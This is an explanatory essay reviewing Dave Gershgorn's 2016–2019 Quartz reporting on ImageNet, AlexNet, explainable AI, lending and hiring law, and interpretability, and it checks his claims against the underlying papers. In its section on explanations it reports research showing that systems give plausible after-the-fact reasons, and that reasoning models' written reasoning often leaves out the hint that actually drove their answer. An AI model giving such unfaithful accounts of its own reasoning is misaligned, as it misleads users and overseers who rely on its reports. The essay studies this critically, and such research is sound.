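# Dave Gershgorn's Quartz reporting on deep learning research and AI interpretability, 2016–2019

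## Gershgorn's beat at Quartz and his history of the ImageNet contest

Dave Gershgorn is a technology journalist who covered artificial intelligence for the business news site Quartz from 2016 to 2019. In those years Google, Facebook, Amazon and other companies were building products on neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple connected units that learn from examples. Even the engineers who trained these programs often could not explain a particular output. Before Quartz, Gershgorn was a news assistant at The New York Times and then an assistant technology editor at Popular Science. According to Talking Biz News, he later wrote about AI and surveillance for OneZero, a technology publication on Medium, covered Microsoft for Insider, and then joined the personal-computer team at the product-review site Wirecutter.

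Two trade sites republished many of his Quartz stories, and their archives give a fair idea of his beat. Nextgov, which covers government technology, carried his pieces on Google's new team for checking the ethics of its AI, on the shaky science behind software that Amazon and Microsoft said could read emotions, and on employers' liability for biased hiring algorithms. It also carried his opinions on the Apple Watch and the appeal of a good keyboard. Defense One republished more of the security stories. One covered a test in which the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition on members of Congress and got 28 false matches to criminal mug shots. Another was about intelligence agencies that wanted a way to tell whether someone had slipped altered images into an AI system's training data.

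Both sites also ran Gershgorn's February 2018 story on the misuse of AI, *AI experts list the real dangers of artificial intelligence*, which first appeared in Quartz. OODA Loop linked to the Nextgov copy in a short notice with the same title, dated 26 February 2018. The story summarised *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a 100-page report by 26 authors from universities, companies and advocacy groups. The report considered attacks that were already possible or plausible within five years, and Gershgorn kept its three headings. The digital harms he listed were automated phishing, faster hacking and tricks that exploit flaws in how AI systems see. The physical harms were drones and driverless cars used as weapons, robot swarms, and attacks from any distance. The political harms were fake images and video, the automatic removal of dissent,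 and persuasion tailored to one person's opinions.

The list is accurate, but it leaves out most of the reasoning. Brundage and colleagues' central point about phishing, for example, was an economic one. Fraudsters used to choose between sending many crude messages and a few well-tailored ones, and automation removes the need to choose. The headline refers to "the real dangers", but the research covered only deliberate ones. Brundage and colleagues set aside accidents, mass unemployment and races between developers who skimp on safety, though they described the last two as "real, important, and urgent". Gershgorn's opening line, that every advance by the good guys is an advance for the bad guys too, is also stronger than their conclusion, since they left open whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead in the long run.

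### How training fills a network with numbers

A unit in a neural network takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the result, often after replacing any negative total with zero. The weights are the strengths of the connections between units. Programmers decide how many units there are and how they connect, but do not choose the weights.

Training does that, and it starts from noise. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* gives a plain account of the procedure. The programmer fills the network with random weights and shows it an example, say a photograph of a dog. The network puts out a probability for every label it knows, and at first these are worthless. An algorithm called backpropagation then works from the last layer back to the first and computes a slope for each weight: how much the error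 would grow if that weight rose slightly. Every weight takes a small step in the direction that shrinks the error:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

If a weight is 0.010, its slope is 0.2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.008. One correction has almost no effect, but training repeats it for every weight over a great many examples, and the guesses slowly improve.

The network behind Gershgorn's two ImageNet articles had 60 million of these weights. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, who built it, described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), which they reprinted in 2017 with a new prologue. They drew the starting weights from a narrow bell curve around zero and averaged the slopes over 128 photographs before each step. People can view the first layer's 96 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, as small patches of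 stripes and colour, but these filters contain only 34,848 weights, about 0.06% of the total. In deeper layers, each weight acts on the output of thousands of others, and a single weight means nothing on its own. Researchers in 2017 described the result as a black box, meaning that anyone can see its inputs and outputs but nobody can see the reasons for those outputs.

The complaint predates the deep learning boom. In their prologue, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recalled that the leading computer-vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of these networks, because a system that learned everything from data gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Most vision researchers still believed in designing systems by hand until a contest result changed their minds.

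### Li's dataset and the July 2017 article

Gershgorn told the story of that contest in July 2017, as it was ending. His article centers on Fei-Fei Li, who in 2006 was a new computer science professor at the University of Illinois. While her colleagues looked for better algorithms, Li thought even the best algorithm would fail if its examples did not reflect the world, so she set out to collect better examples. The university's Grainger College of Engineering posted a summary of the article on 26 July, titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

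Li used WordNet, a kind of dictionary that the Princeton psychologist George Miller had begun in the 1980s, for a list of things to photograph. WordNet nests words by meaning, so "dog" is under "canine" and "canine" is under "mammal". Gershgorn wrote that the planned categories ranged from pandas and churches to abstract ideas like love. According to Understanding AI, Li wrote in her memoir that she removed intangible nouns such as "truth" and kept about 22,000 countable objects.

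Finding the pictures was harder. Li first thought of paying undergraduates $10 an hour, but Gershgorn reported that, by a rough calculation, they would need 90 years. Li's memoir gives a little over 18 years, an estimate made after she and her student Jia Deng had streamlined the work. The two figures may therefore describe different stages, though Gershgorn didn't explain how his was calculated. Li's team also tried letting software choose the pictures, and dropped the idea because the dataset could then never be better than the software of its day. Federal funders turned her down. Then a graduate student mentioned Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service through which people around the world do small online tasks for pennies. Li told Gershgorn she knew that day that the project would happen.

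The dataset still took two and a half years, including time spent developing statistical models to catch careless or cheating workers. In 2009 the team published 3.2 million labelled images in 5,247 categories. The conference gave them a poster rather than a talk, and they handed out ImageNet-branded pens to attract interest.

Accounts of ImageNet's size vary because the name can refer to the full collection or to the part of it used in the yearly contest. The full collection eventually grew to about 15 million images in about 22,000 categories. The contest, which began in 2010, used only about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. The older European contest that Li's team joined forces with had 20 categories.

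### What the 2012 winners won by

Contest programs make five guesses per photograph, and top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five is the correct label. Allowing five guesses is forgiving but reasonable, since a photograph can show both a dog and a sofa and still have only one official label. On the 2010 version of the test, the Toronto network had a top-5 error of 17.0%, but its single best guess was wrong 37.5% of the time. Gershgorn reported the contest's results as "accuracy" and did not mention the five guesses.

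In 2012 the Toronto entry had a top-5 error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The gap was 10.9 percentage points (Gershgorn's 10.8 differs only by rounding), or 109 fewer errors per 1,000 test photographs. The Toronto entry therefore made a little over 41% fewer errors than the runner-up.

In 2017 Gershgorn correctly gave the winner's margin as 10.8 percentage points, "41% better than the next best". His 2018 article calls it "a huge 10.8% margin", which omits "points" and could be read as a 10.8% cut in the runner-up's errors. That would have reduced the error rate from 26.2% to only 23.4%. Specialists make mistakes with these figures too. Li and Krishna (2022) wrote in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars* that the winner's accuracy was 41 percent higher than that of the second-place entry. The second-place accuracy was 73.8%, so a 41% increase would give an impossible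 104%. Accuracy actually rose from 73.8% to 84.7%, an increase of about 15%.

### Krizhevsky's account, and the museum's

In June 2018, Quartz published Gershgorn's profile of Alex Krizhevsky, who built the winning network as a graduate student. The network became known as AlexNet, after him. Gershgorn wrote that Krizhevsky had never talked to the media before. The occasion was a company announcement that Krizhevsky was joining Dessa, a startup whose work included a system to help Scotiabank spot customers likely to fall behind on payments.

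By this account, Krizhevsky had seen other researchers run one of his adviser Geoffrey Hinton's earlier algorithms on graphics processors, video game chips that do many small calculations at once. He tried the chips on networks with more layers. In 2011 a fellow student, Ilya Sutskever, heard about ImageNet and saw that Krizhevsky's code could handle it. Hinton resisted at first because he wanted networks that learned without labels, and this one would need people to label each picture. After six months they matched the best existing results, and after six more they had the winning entry. A single training run took five or six days. Job and acquisition offers followed within weeks, and Google hired all three.

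Seven years later the Computer History Museum in California released the original AlexNet code, with a history by its curator Hansen Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. Hsu's account fits well with Gershgorn's. It too says that Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky and that a year of adjusting and retraining followed, and it adds that the machine, with two Nvidia cards, stood in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. Hinton told the museum that Sutskever thought they should do it, Krizhevsky "made it work" and Hinton himself "got the Nobel Prize". The agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than it appears, because they rely largely on the same witnesses. Hinton reviewed Hsu's text, and Krizhevsky supplied clarifications.

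Gershgorn and Hsu differ on what came before Krizhevsky's network. Gershgorn called the neural network a "fringe idea" and told the story as if Krizhevsky had been the first to run deep image networks on graphics processors. Hsu records that in 2011 a network called DanNet, which Dan Cireşan and others had trained on graphics processors in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests. Those contests used smaller datasets and did not win over the field. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton openly compared their own design with one of Cireşan's. They did not originate the idea of training deep image networks on graphics processors, but making it work at ImageNet's scale was still a large achievement.

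The profile gives a better account of the name. Google had asked an intern, Wojciech Zaremba, to rebuild the network from the published paper. By company custom, his copy was called WojNet until Google hired the original network's author. Hsu also warns that many programs now labelled AlexNet are reconstructions from the paper.

### Whether bigger data did it

In 2017 Gershgorn wrote that winning accuracy had risen from 71.8% to 97.3% over the contest's seven-year run, "effectively proving that bigger data leads to better decisions". The error rate fell from 28.2% to 2.7%, a drop of about 90%.

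The contest's training set stayed about the same size while the methods changed. The organisers' 2015 account gives about 1.26 million training images for 2010, 1.23 million for 2011 and 1.28 million for 2012, after which the set for this task did not change. In 2010 and 2011 the winners used support vector machines, an older technique that sorts images by features people have designed, and the second year's winner barely improved on the first. Then a deep network entered and the error rate dropped by ten percentage points. By 2014 every high-scoring entry was a deep network, and the networks kept getting deeper.

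The 15.3% entry averaged the outputs of seven networks, two of which had first trained on extra data, the whole ImageNet collection. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also reported a version trained only on the contest's images, which had an error of 16.4%. The millions of additional photographs and the two additional networks together accounted for about one percentage point of a lead of nearly eleven.

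Li's bet on size was still reasonable, because the size of the dataset was probably what let deep networks win at all. The evidence for that comes from the details of 2012 rather than the seven-year curve. LeCun had described a similar network in 1998, with seven layers and 60,000 weights. AlexNet had eight layers and a thousand times as many weights, and a network that large can memorise a small set of pictures and then fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. Even 1.2 million photographs were too few to prevent it, so the Toronto team cropped and mirrored each one in up to 2,048 ways, and wrote that without this they would have had to use much smaller networks. They also switched off a random half of the units in two layers at every training step, so that no unit could rely on particular others. The design would very likely have failed on the datasets of a few years earlier, which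 had tens of thousands of images.

A proper test of Gershgorn's claim would involve training one network on increasingly large portions of the data and measuring its error. The contest did roughly the opposite, using the same data to compare different programs.

### Whether programs beat people

In the same sentence Gershgorn wrote that the programs had ended up "surpassing human abilities". The comparison goes back to the organisers' 2015 account, which reported human results from two people. Each picked five labels per test photograph from the list of 1,000. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong.

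A program with an error of 2.7% did beat both labellers, and the first labeller's 1,500 images are enough to rule out luck in that comparison. But two people are too few to establish a human level. Their error rates differ by more than a factor of two, and the one that became the benchmark belongs to the person who had practised more. The task was also an odd one to give a person. More than a third of the first labeller's mistakes came from fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, and about a quarter from not realising that the right label was on the list. Programs trained on a thousand or so examples of each breed have an obvious advantage at such distinctions, but that is little evidence of how well they see in general.

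Others repeated the figure without these details. Brundage and colleagues cited a "human benchmark of 95%" in the report that Gershgorn covered in February 2018, and Li and Krishna wrote of "superhuman levels" in 2022.

The official labels also became a problem as scores approached the maximum. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had people relabel the contest's validation images under a more careful procedure. Measured against the new labels, the gains of recent programs were substantially smaller than the published ones. Some of the late progress evidently came from matching quirks in the original labels. The finding concerns programs newer than those of 2012 and doesn't cast doubt on that year's eleven-point lead, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of about a point near the maximum score.

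Gershgorn was more careful later in the article than in its summary line. He wrote that many people considered ImageNet solved, but only in the sense of naming the object in a picture. A program can do that without knowing what the object is for, where it came from or how it affects the things around it. He concluded that such a program "doesn't actually understand" the picture.

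## Reports on explaining a decision to the person it affects

In December 2016, Quartz reported on a system that answers a question about a photograph, marks part of the picture and writes a sentence giving a reason. Its designers, at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Germany, called this "pointing and justification". Nature World News (2016) retold the story on 23 December. Digital Watch also retold it in *New research brings AI algorithms closer to being able to explain themselves*, quoting Quartz's description of software that "picks an idea from the mind of a machine" and puts it into terms people can understand.

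Park, Hendricks and colleagues (2016) had claimed less than that. In *Attentive Explanations*, they warned that the sentences might not reflect how the system reached its answer. Both retellings also presented the system as only able to recognise human actions, when it could also answer open questions, such as which room a photograph showed.

### How the system answers, points and writes

The system first picks an answer. A 152-layer image network divides the photograph into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and describes each of the 196 cells with a list of numbers. Another network reads the question word by word and turns it into a list of its own. The system multiplies the lists together, and further layers convert the result into a score for each cell. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

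weight of a cell = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all 196 cells

If there were only two cells, with scores of 2 and 0, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. The system uses the weights to average the cells' descriptions, combines the average with the question and chooses one of 3,000 common answers. Researchers call this weighting "attention", and an attention map shows the weights laid over the photograph.

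Next the system uses its answer, the photograph and the question to compute a new set of weights, which gives a second map. A network then writes the sentence from these, one word at a time. The system has already produced its answer by then, so the sentence is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one that comes after or alongside a decision and may not match the process behind it.

One of Park and colleagues' examples shows a traffic light, with the question "Should we stop?" The correct answer was yes, but the system answered no and wrote, "Because the light is green." Park and colleagues suggested that it had mistaken a red light for a green one. It may have, but it might also have picked "no" for an unrelated reason, and the writing network might then have produced the reason people usually give for that answer at a traffic light. The explanation would read the same in both cases. Someone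 could test this by changing the colour of the light in the photograph and seeing whether the answer changed.

### What people wrote, and how the system scored

The system learned to give reasons by training on explanations people had written. Crowd workers saw a photograph, a question and the correct answer, and completed a sentence beginning with "because". They wrote about 30,000 explanations for 20,000 photographs. For a second collection, workers explained how they could tell what someone was doing in 18,030 photographs covering 397 activities. They had to use at least ten words and avoid naming the activity. One worker wrote that a juggler had two balls in his hands while two were in the air.

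The workers explained why an answer was right without knowing anything about how the network had reached it. Their explanations could therefore teach the system how people justify answers, but not how to describe how it reached its own.

Park and colleagues tested the system's explanations on 250 photographs from each collection. Three people compared each explanation with a human one, without knowing which was which. At least two of the three rated the system's explanation as good as the human one or better in 33.6% of the question cases and 26.4% of the activity cases. In a separate check, 29.7% of the system's explanations for questions were exact copies from its training data, compared with 0.66% for activities. Park and colleagues thought the copying happened because the training set had only one explanation per question.

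*Multimodal Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the work, reported higher scores of 45.1% and 38.2%. The first increase came with a larger set of questions and explanations. The second is probably not an improvement. For activities, all five automatic measures of similarity to human sentences are identical in the two papers, which suggests that the system wrote the same sentences. However, the test had changed and now used 1,000 examples, all of which the system had answered correctly. An older rival system's score also rose, from 7.6% to 17.4%, while its automatic measures stayed the same.

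### Plausible sentences and faithful ones

The main objection to the system is that its explanations can sound right without being faithful to the process that produced the decision. Kate Saenko, a computer scientist at Boston University, explained the worry in the university's *Making Artificial Intelligence Intelligible*. She said that if asked why she wore a particular shirt, she could come up with a rationalisation without knowing the real reason. Likewise, a network's explanation for labelling an image a dog might list ears, a tail and fur when the network had actually learned that all white objects are dogs. Saenko's laboratory shared a US defence research grant with Trevor Darrell, one of the Berkeley system's designers.

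She also pointed out that people may reject a faithful explanation. Suppose most kitchens in a training set have a woman in them, and a network learns to answer "woman" whenever an image shows a kitchen. An explanation that highlights the kitchen is correct, but a human judge would call it terrible. The percentages that Park and colleagues collected from human judges therefore measure plausibility, and a system could raise them without making its explanations more faithful.

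Park and colleagues separated two kinds of explanation. An introspective explanation reflects the network's decision process, while a justification gives evidence for the answer in terms that people can follow. They classed their model's sentences as justifications and wrote that the model "does not fully explain the inner-workings of deep architectures". They added that people's own explanations do not always match their initial reasoning either. They offered the first attention map, the one used to produce the answer, as a view inside the system. Zeynep Akata, a member of the team, still drew the same distinction five years later, when she spoke to Authaler for *Towards AI systems that can explain decisions* (2021).

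This defence is fair, but the team's own measurements show why the distinction matters. They asked people to mark the evidence in each photograph and compared those marks with both maps, on a scale where 1 means full agreement on the ranking of regions and 0 means none. For activities, the map behind the explanation scored 0.37 and the map behind the decision scored 0.04. The system based its decision on one set of regions and then pointed to another that better matched the evidence people had marked. For questions the gap was smaller, 0.31 against 0.23. Even the map behind the decision is only a rough guide, because each cell's description already includes information from the surrounding picture.

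The 2018 paper has better evidence that the explanations are useful. Park and colleagues showed people a photograph, the correct answer and the system's explanation, but not the system's own answer, and asked them to guess whether the system had been right. It had been right half the time. Explanations raised the share of correct guesses from 51.5% to 80.5% for activities, and from 57.5% to 70.0% for questions. This helps anyone trying to catch errors. But the network that writes the explanation is given the system's answer first, so the explanation can reveal that answer, and a reader can see that it is wrong without learning why the system chose it. In an example from the 2016 paper, the system mistook manual labour for power yoga and explained that the man was "sitting on a yoga mat".

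Saenko, Vitali Petsiuk and Abir Das presented a more direct test in 2018. A second program hides the parts of the picture that an explanation highlights, and the network processes the picture again. If its decision stays the same, those parts were not essential. The test doesn't rely on people's opinions of the explanation, but the missing pieces may themselves affect the network's decision, and the method checks a highlighted region rather than a written sentence.

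Quartz covered a similar project in February 2017, in which a program played the video game Frogger and described its moves in plain English. Mark Riedl, who led the project, explained in a notice on Georgia Tech's site that the program was predicting how a human would describe its situation. The notice's title, *This AI translates its internal monologue for humans to understand* (2017), suggests instead that the descriptions reveal the program's thoughts. The difference matters in practice because explanations can lead people to trust a system too much, as MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) warned.

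Researchers have since found the same problem in language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured it in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, kept the cases where a hint changed the model's answer, and checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The method is still good because the researchers planted one cause of the answer and therefore knew what a faithful account should include.

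### Reasons for refusing a loan

In lending, an explanation that misstates the reasons for a decision can break the law. Gershgorn's May 2018 article on bank lending centered on rules that apply to banks but not to technology companies. According to American Banker's *Can AI’s ‘black box’ problem be solved?*, a bank cannot run an AI model unless it can show its executives and regulators that the model is fair, safe and explainable.

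The contrast with banks is sound for most of what technology companies do, since a company that tags photographs does not owe anyone a reason for a tag. It is less sound when a technology company lends money. Financial technology firms must also follow fair-lending laws, although there are gaps in how agencies oversee them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Algorithmic Transparency Requirements for Lending Platforms Using Automated Decision Systems*. Banks are supervised more closely, but both kinds of lender must give rejected borrowers reasons.

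That duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law from the 1970s, and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must either give the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The official commentary on the regulation also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered. In effect, the explanation must be faithful to the decision, so a sentence that merely resembled a loan officer's usual reasons would not comply.

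A lender must name the main factors in its decision but need not explain how or why each one counted against the applicant. For example, it can cite "length of employment" without saying how long would have been enough.

A traditional scorecard makes a decision easy to explain because each factor adds a fixed number of points. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income, where the average applicant gets 35, and 15 for length of employment, where the average is 20. The applicant is 15 points below average on income and 5 below on employment, so income is the first reason for the low score. A speech published by the Federal Reserve (2018) said that machine learning imposes much less structure on the data than rules that programmers set in advance. In a neural network, the effect of income may depend on savings, debts and dozens of other inputs, and there may be no single correct way to calculate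 how much each one contributed to the decision.

Lenders can approximate the reasons for a decision by varying one input at a time, or by fitting a simpler model that behaves like the complex one and reading the reasons from that. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, thought such simplified models useful for teaching professionals to predict what a system will do and how it might fail, but stressed that they are only approximations. This is a serious weakness for a rejected borrower, because a simple model can match the complex one on most applications and still give the wrong reason for that borrower's rejection.

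The duty remains in force in 2026. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, told lenders that they had to give specific and accurate reasons even when they used a complex algorithm. The duty does not depend on that guidance, because Congress wrote it into the statute. The European Union's data protection law, which took effect in the month of Gershgorn's article, is broader. Many people read it as giving those affected by automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

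### Jared and the lacrosse team

American law gives rejected job applicants no comparable general right to be told why. It regulates hiring mainly by banning discrimination, the subject of Gershgorn's October 2018 article "Companies Are on the Hook If Their Hiring Algorithms Are Biased", which Nextgov ran.

The article is probably the source of one of the most repeated stories about hiring software. A company that sold a résumé-screening tool examined its model and found that two of the strongest signs of good job performance were being named Jared and having played high school lacrosse. Mark Girouard, an employment lawyer at Nilan Johnson Lewis, probably told Quartz the story. In the firm's *Big Data in Hiring*, he warned employers that this kind of product might screen out one sex or race more than another.

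The story spread quickly. In December 2018, *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen) attributed it to "one resume screening company" and called the two factors strong signals of success. Hannah Hilligoss, a Harvard law student, later wrote that they were the two most predictive factors and that the algorithm was selecting affluent white men. By 2023, *The Dangers of Employee Recruitment on Autopilot*, from the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins, described them as the factors "most determinative of job performance". None of these accounts includes the details needed to check the story, such as the name of the tool or employer, or the number of employees in the data.

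That number matters because in a company with 200 employees, three Jareds with excellent reviews might be enough for a model to favour the name. Hilligoss's interpretation, that the model had picked up the privileges of past employees, is plausible, particularly for lacrosse. But the pattern could also have been a coincidence in a small dataset, and the anecdote doesn't contain enough information to tell.

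An audit of this kind can show which inputs a model relies on, which can expose an indefensible rule. It cannot show why those inputs were correlated with past success, or whether the tool rejects some groups more often than others. It also works best when the rule is absurd. The problem with relying on the name "Jared" is obvious, but Rieke and Bogen described an employer whose best predictor of how long workers stayed was their distance from work. That rule seems reasonable, but distance was strongly correlated with race. Removing race from the data would not have solved the problem, because distance carried much of the same information. Outside auditors may also lack the access they need. A data scientist told TechTarget that vendors do not always want to disclose how their tools work, partly because disclosure invites criticism.

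Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies a different test from the audit. It covers both deliberate discrimination and practices that look neutral but have a discriminatory effect. An employer can therefore be liable for a tool it bought and does not understand, as Gershgorn's headline stated, but Rieke and Bogen found the law ambiguous on how this applies to predictive software. An April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to cases about discriminatory effects, but it did not change the statute.

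Finding evidence of such effects requires counting who gets rejected. In *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Smith (2026) described a study by Rishi Bommasani, Sarah Bana and colleagues that counted rejections position by position for employers whose screening systems came from the same few vendors. The same applicants were rejected repeatedly, and the researchers found "clear racial disparities".

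## The December 2017 article on why AI decisions cannot be explained

On 7 December 2017, hundreds of researchers met at a symposium in Long Beach, California, to discuss how people might understand the outputs of neural networks. The symposium was part of NIPS, the largest annual machine-learning conference. Quartz published Gershgorn's article on the problem, *AI is now so complex its creators can't trust why it makes decisions*, the same day. He described the networks' black-box nature as a drawback of their design, which can have millions of connections and was finally shown to work in 2012.

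All four researchers Gershgorn quoted were taking part. Jason Yosinski of Uber and Andrew Gordon Wilson of Cornell University were two of the five organisers, who published the proceedings as *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues, 2017). Hanna Wallach of Microsoft and Kiri Wagstaff of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory spoke on a panel, according to NIPS's listing of the discussion (2017). All four thought explanations mattered, but for different reasons.

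### Five reasons for wanting an explanation

Yosinski's first reason was that people do not want arbitrary decisions from a person or machine they cannot understand. He said society would need to know why models decide as they do before accepting them.

Wagstaff was worried about the consequences of a mistake, because a spacecraft orbiting Mars may be 200 million miles away, where nobody can repair it, and may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to send. She asked why the people running a mission would let a program control it without knowing the reasons for its choices. Her own software had the more modest job of picking interesting pictures out of the millions that spacecraft take. A scientist who sees only those pictures won't notice a valuable one that the software passed over, and can't tell whether it chose by colour, shape or the arrangement of the scene.

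Wallach was concerned about bias and objected to treating the systems as "infallible and impartial black boxes" as the stakes rose. Gershgorn added that algorithms can amplify biases in the data they learn from.

In 2007 Wilson was on a team building a new kind of PET scanner, a medical imaging machine, and had to track a particle through a tank of xenon. At his adviser's suggestion, he used a neural network to locate the particle from the light it gave off. This solved the engineering problem, but Wilson also wanted to know what rule the network had found connecting light to position. He thought that reading this rule could have opened a new line of research. In the abstract for NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning* symposium, the organisers made a similar case, using the example of a model that predicts crime and might also show what drives it. This hope is more realistic for xenon than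 for crime, because the light in the tank came from the particle, while a model trained on police records may learn where the police patrol rather than what drives crime.

Yosinski's second reason was that engineers struggle to improve a system when they don't know why it fails. Once they do know, he said, "oftentimes the solution is a foregone conclusion". A case described in Scientific American supports his point. In the early 1990s Dean Pomerleau trained a network to steer a vehicle, and a bridge confused it. After a lot of testing, in which he varied the pictures and watched the outputs rather than reading the weights, he found that the network had been using grassy roadsides to tell which way the road went. The obvious remedy was to train it on roads without grass.

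An explanation that serves one of these purposes may be useless for another. A plausible but wrong explanation might persuade the public to accept a model, but an engineer who believed it would fix the wrong thing, and Wilson would have learned false physics from it. An auditor can check a hiring tool for bias by counting its rejections, without knowing how the tool works.

Other reporters had raised the problem earlier that year. In *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI*, Knight (2017) used an experimental Nvidia self-driving car to argue that deep learning should not spread through medicine and finance until its creators understood it better. Cliff Kuang wrote about the subject for The New York Times Magazine in November. Gershgorn's short article added the scientists' reasons to Knight's warning, along with Wallach's doubts about what "interpretability" means.

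### Wallach's "latent construct"

Wallach told Gershgorn that one of the biggest challenges was simply defining interpretability. She called it a latent construct, a social science term for something researchers cannot observe directly and have to infer from things they can. A psychologist cannot see depression, for example, but can ask about sleep, appetite and mood and check whether the answers fit together. On this view, researchers have to find out whether a model is interpretable by giving it to people and watching how they use, misuse and misunderstand it, because having few parts or coming with a colourful chart is not enough.

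Such an experiment might give two groups the same model with different explanations, then ask both to predict its next output or spot its mistakes. The Berkeley team ran a similar test in 2018, in which people guessed whether a system had answered correctly.

Gershgorn asked whether it is enough for experts to know why Facebook's algorithm shows someone a post, or whether the user should know too. He also asked whether a doctor needs the reason for a recommended treatment, or whether hospitals need a new kind of specialist to oversee the software. He reasonably left both questions open. A chart of neuron outputs may be clear to an engineer but meaningless to a doctor with ten minutes per patient, so calling a model interpretable makes little sense without specifying who will use the explanation and for what task.

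### Dumbbells with arms

Gershgorn used pictures that Google had published two years earlier to illustrate how networks pick up unwanted associations. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) wanted to see what an image network had learned about a given kind of object. They started with random noise and gradually changed the pixels so that the network rated the image more and more highly as, say, a banana. The network's weights, which training adjusts to fit a fixed set of photographs, stayed the same throughout. The method worked poorly until the team added a constraint that made the images statistically more like real photographs, in which neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

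When Mordvintsev and colleagues used the network to generate pictures of dumbbells, the pictures also showed muscular arms. They suggested that the network might never have seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that pictures like these could help people correct such mistakes.

Gershgorn called this a relatively harmless bias, and warned that similar associations with race, gender or sexual orientation would be less benign. The pictures suggest that arms help an image score highly as a dumbbell, but they don't show that the network needs to see arms to recognise one. It might well have recognised a bare dumbbell on a gym floor. Showing it bare dumbbells would have settled the question, but Mordvintsev and colleagues reported no such test.

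### Birds, bark and Raghu's paper

In his last technical example, Gershgorn wrote that Maithra Raghu, a researcher at Google, had fixed a similar association, between birds and tree bark. By his account, she looked at which neurons were active when a network processed pictures of birds, worked out which responded to the bird and which to the bark, and turned the bark neurons off. He attributed the result to a paper presented at NIPS.

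The paper Raghu presented there was almost certainly *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017). It contains no such experiment, and neither does her plain-language summary, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with SVCCA* (Raghu, 2017), which Google posted nine days before the article appeared. The article is therefore the only source for the bark story. Raghu may have told Gershgorn about unpublished work, or used birds and bark to illustrate what such methods might make possible.

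SVCCA is a method for comparing what two networks, or two layers, have learned. Comparing them neuron by neuron does not work well, because two networks that start from different random weights can store the same information in different places. Raghu and colleagues describe each neuron by its outputs on a set of images, so 50 images give a list of 50 numbers. The method then has two steps:

1. Singular value decomposition finds the mixtures of neurons along which a layer's outputs vary most. The researchers keep enough mixtures to account for 99% of the variation and discard the rest, which is mostly noise.
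2. Canonical correlation analysis adjusts the mixtures from the two layers so that they pair up, with the outputs in each pair rising and falling together as closely as possible.

The average correlation gives a single score:

similarity = sum of the pairs' correlations ÷ number of pairs

Suppose one network has two neurons whose outputs, a and b, are independent and have equal variance. A second network has two neurons that output a + b and a − b. Ignoring signs, each neuron in the first network has a correlation of about 0.71 with each neuron in the second. But half the sum of the second network's outputs is a, and half their difference is b. SVCCA finds both combinations, so both correlations are 1 and the networks get a perfect similarity score.

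Raghu and colleagues ran most of their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In a layer of 512 neurons, they could discard everything except 25 mixtures of neurons and the network stayed nearly as accurate. Keeping 100 well-chosen neurons gave lower accuracy than keeping the first 20 mixtures, so the team concluded that each of the 20 drew on five or more neurons on average. They also found that the layers nearest the input reached their final state first during training, which suggested that freezing those layers early and adjusting only the rest would reduce the computation needed for training.

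These findings make the bark story harder to accept as Gershgorn told it. If a network represents bark through a combination of many neurons, turning off a few would remove only part of that representation and damage whatever else those neurons help to represent. Some networks may still have neurons that respond mainly to bark. A convincing demonstration would have to show that, with those neurons turned off, the network could still recognise a bird in flight and no longer mistook a bare tree trunk for a bird, but Gershgorn gave no such results.

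Yet his hopeful ending depends on the example, which he took as a sign that putting a network's work into terms people understand "isn't impossible". That conclusion fits poorly with the headline about creators who can't trust their own systems. In the article itself, programmers don't know why a system decides as it does, but the people who might not trust it are those who would run a Mars mission. Facebook, one of his examples, trusted its networks enough to have them tag users' friends in photographs.

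### Whether explanations are necessary

Gershgorn quoted nobody who thought explanations unnecessary, although the organisers had invited arguments on both sides and scheduled a debate. NIPS's listing of the debate (2017) names Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, and Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana, both of Microsoft. The article came out too early to report what they said, but arguments doubting the need for explanations were already in print.

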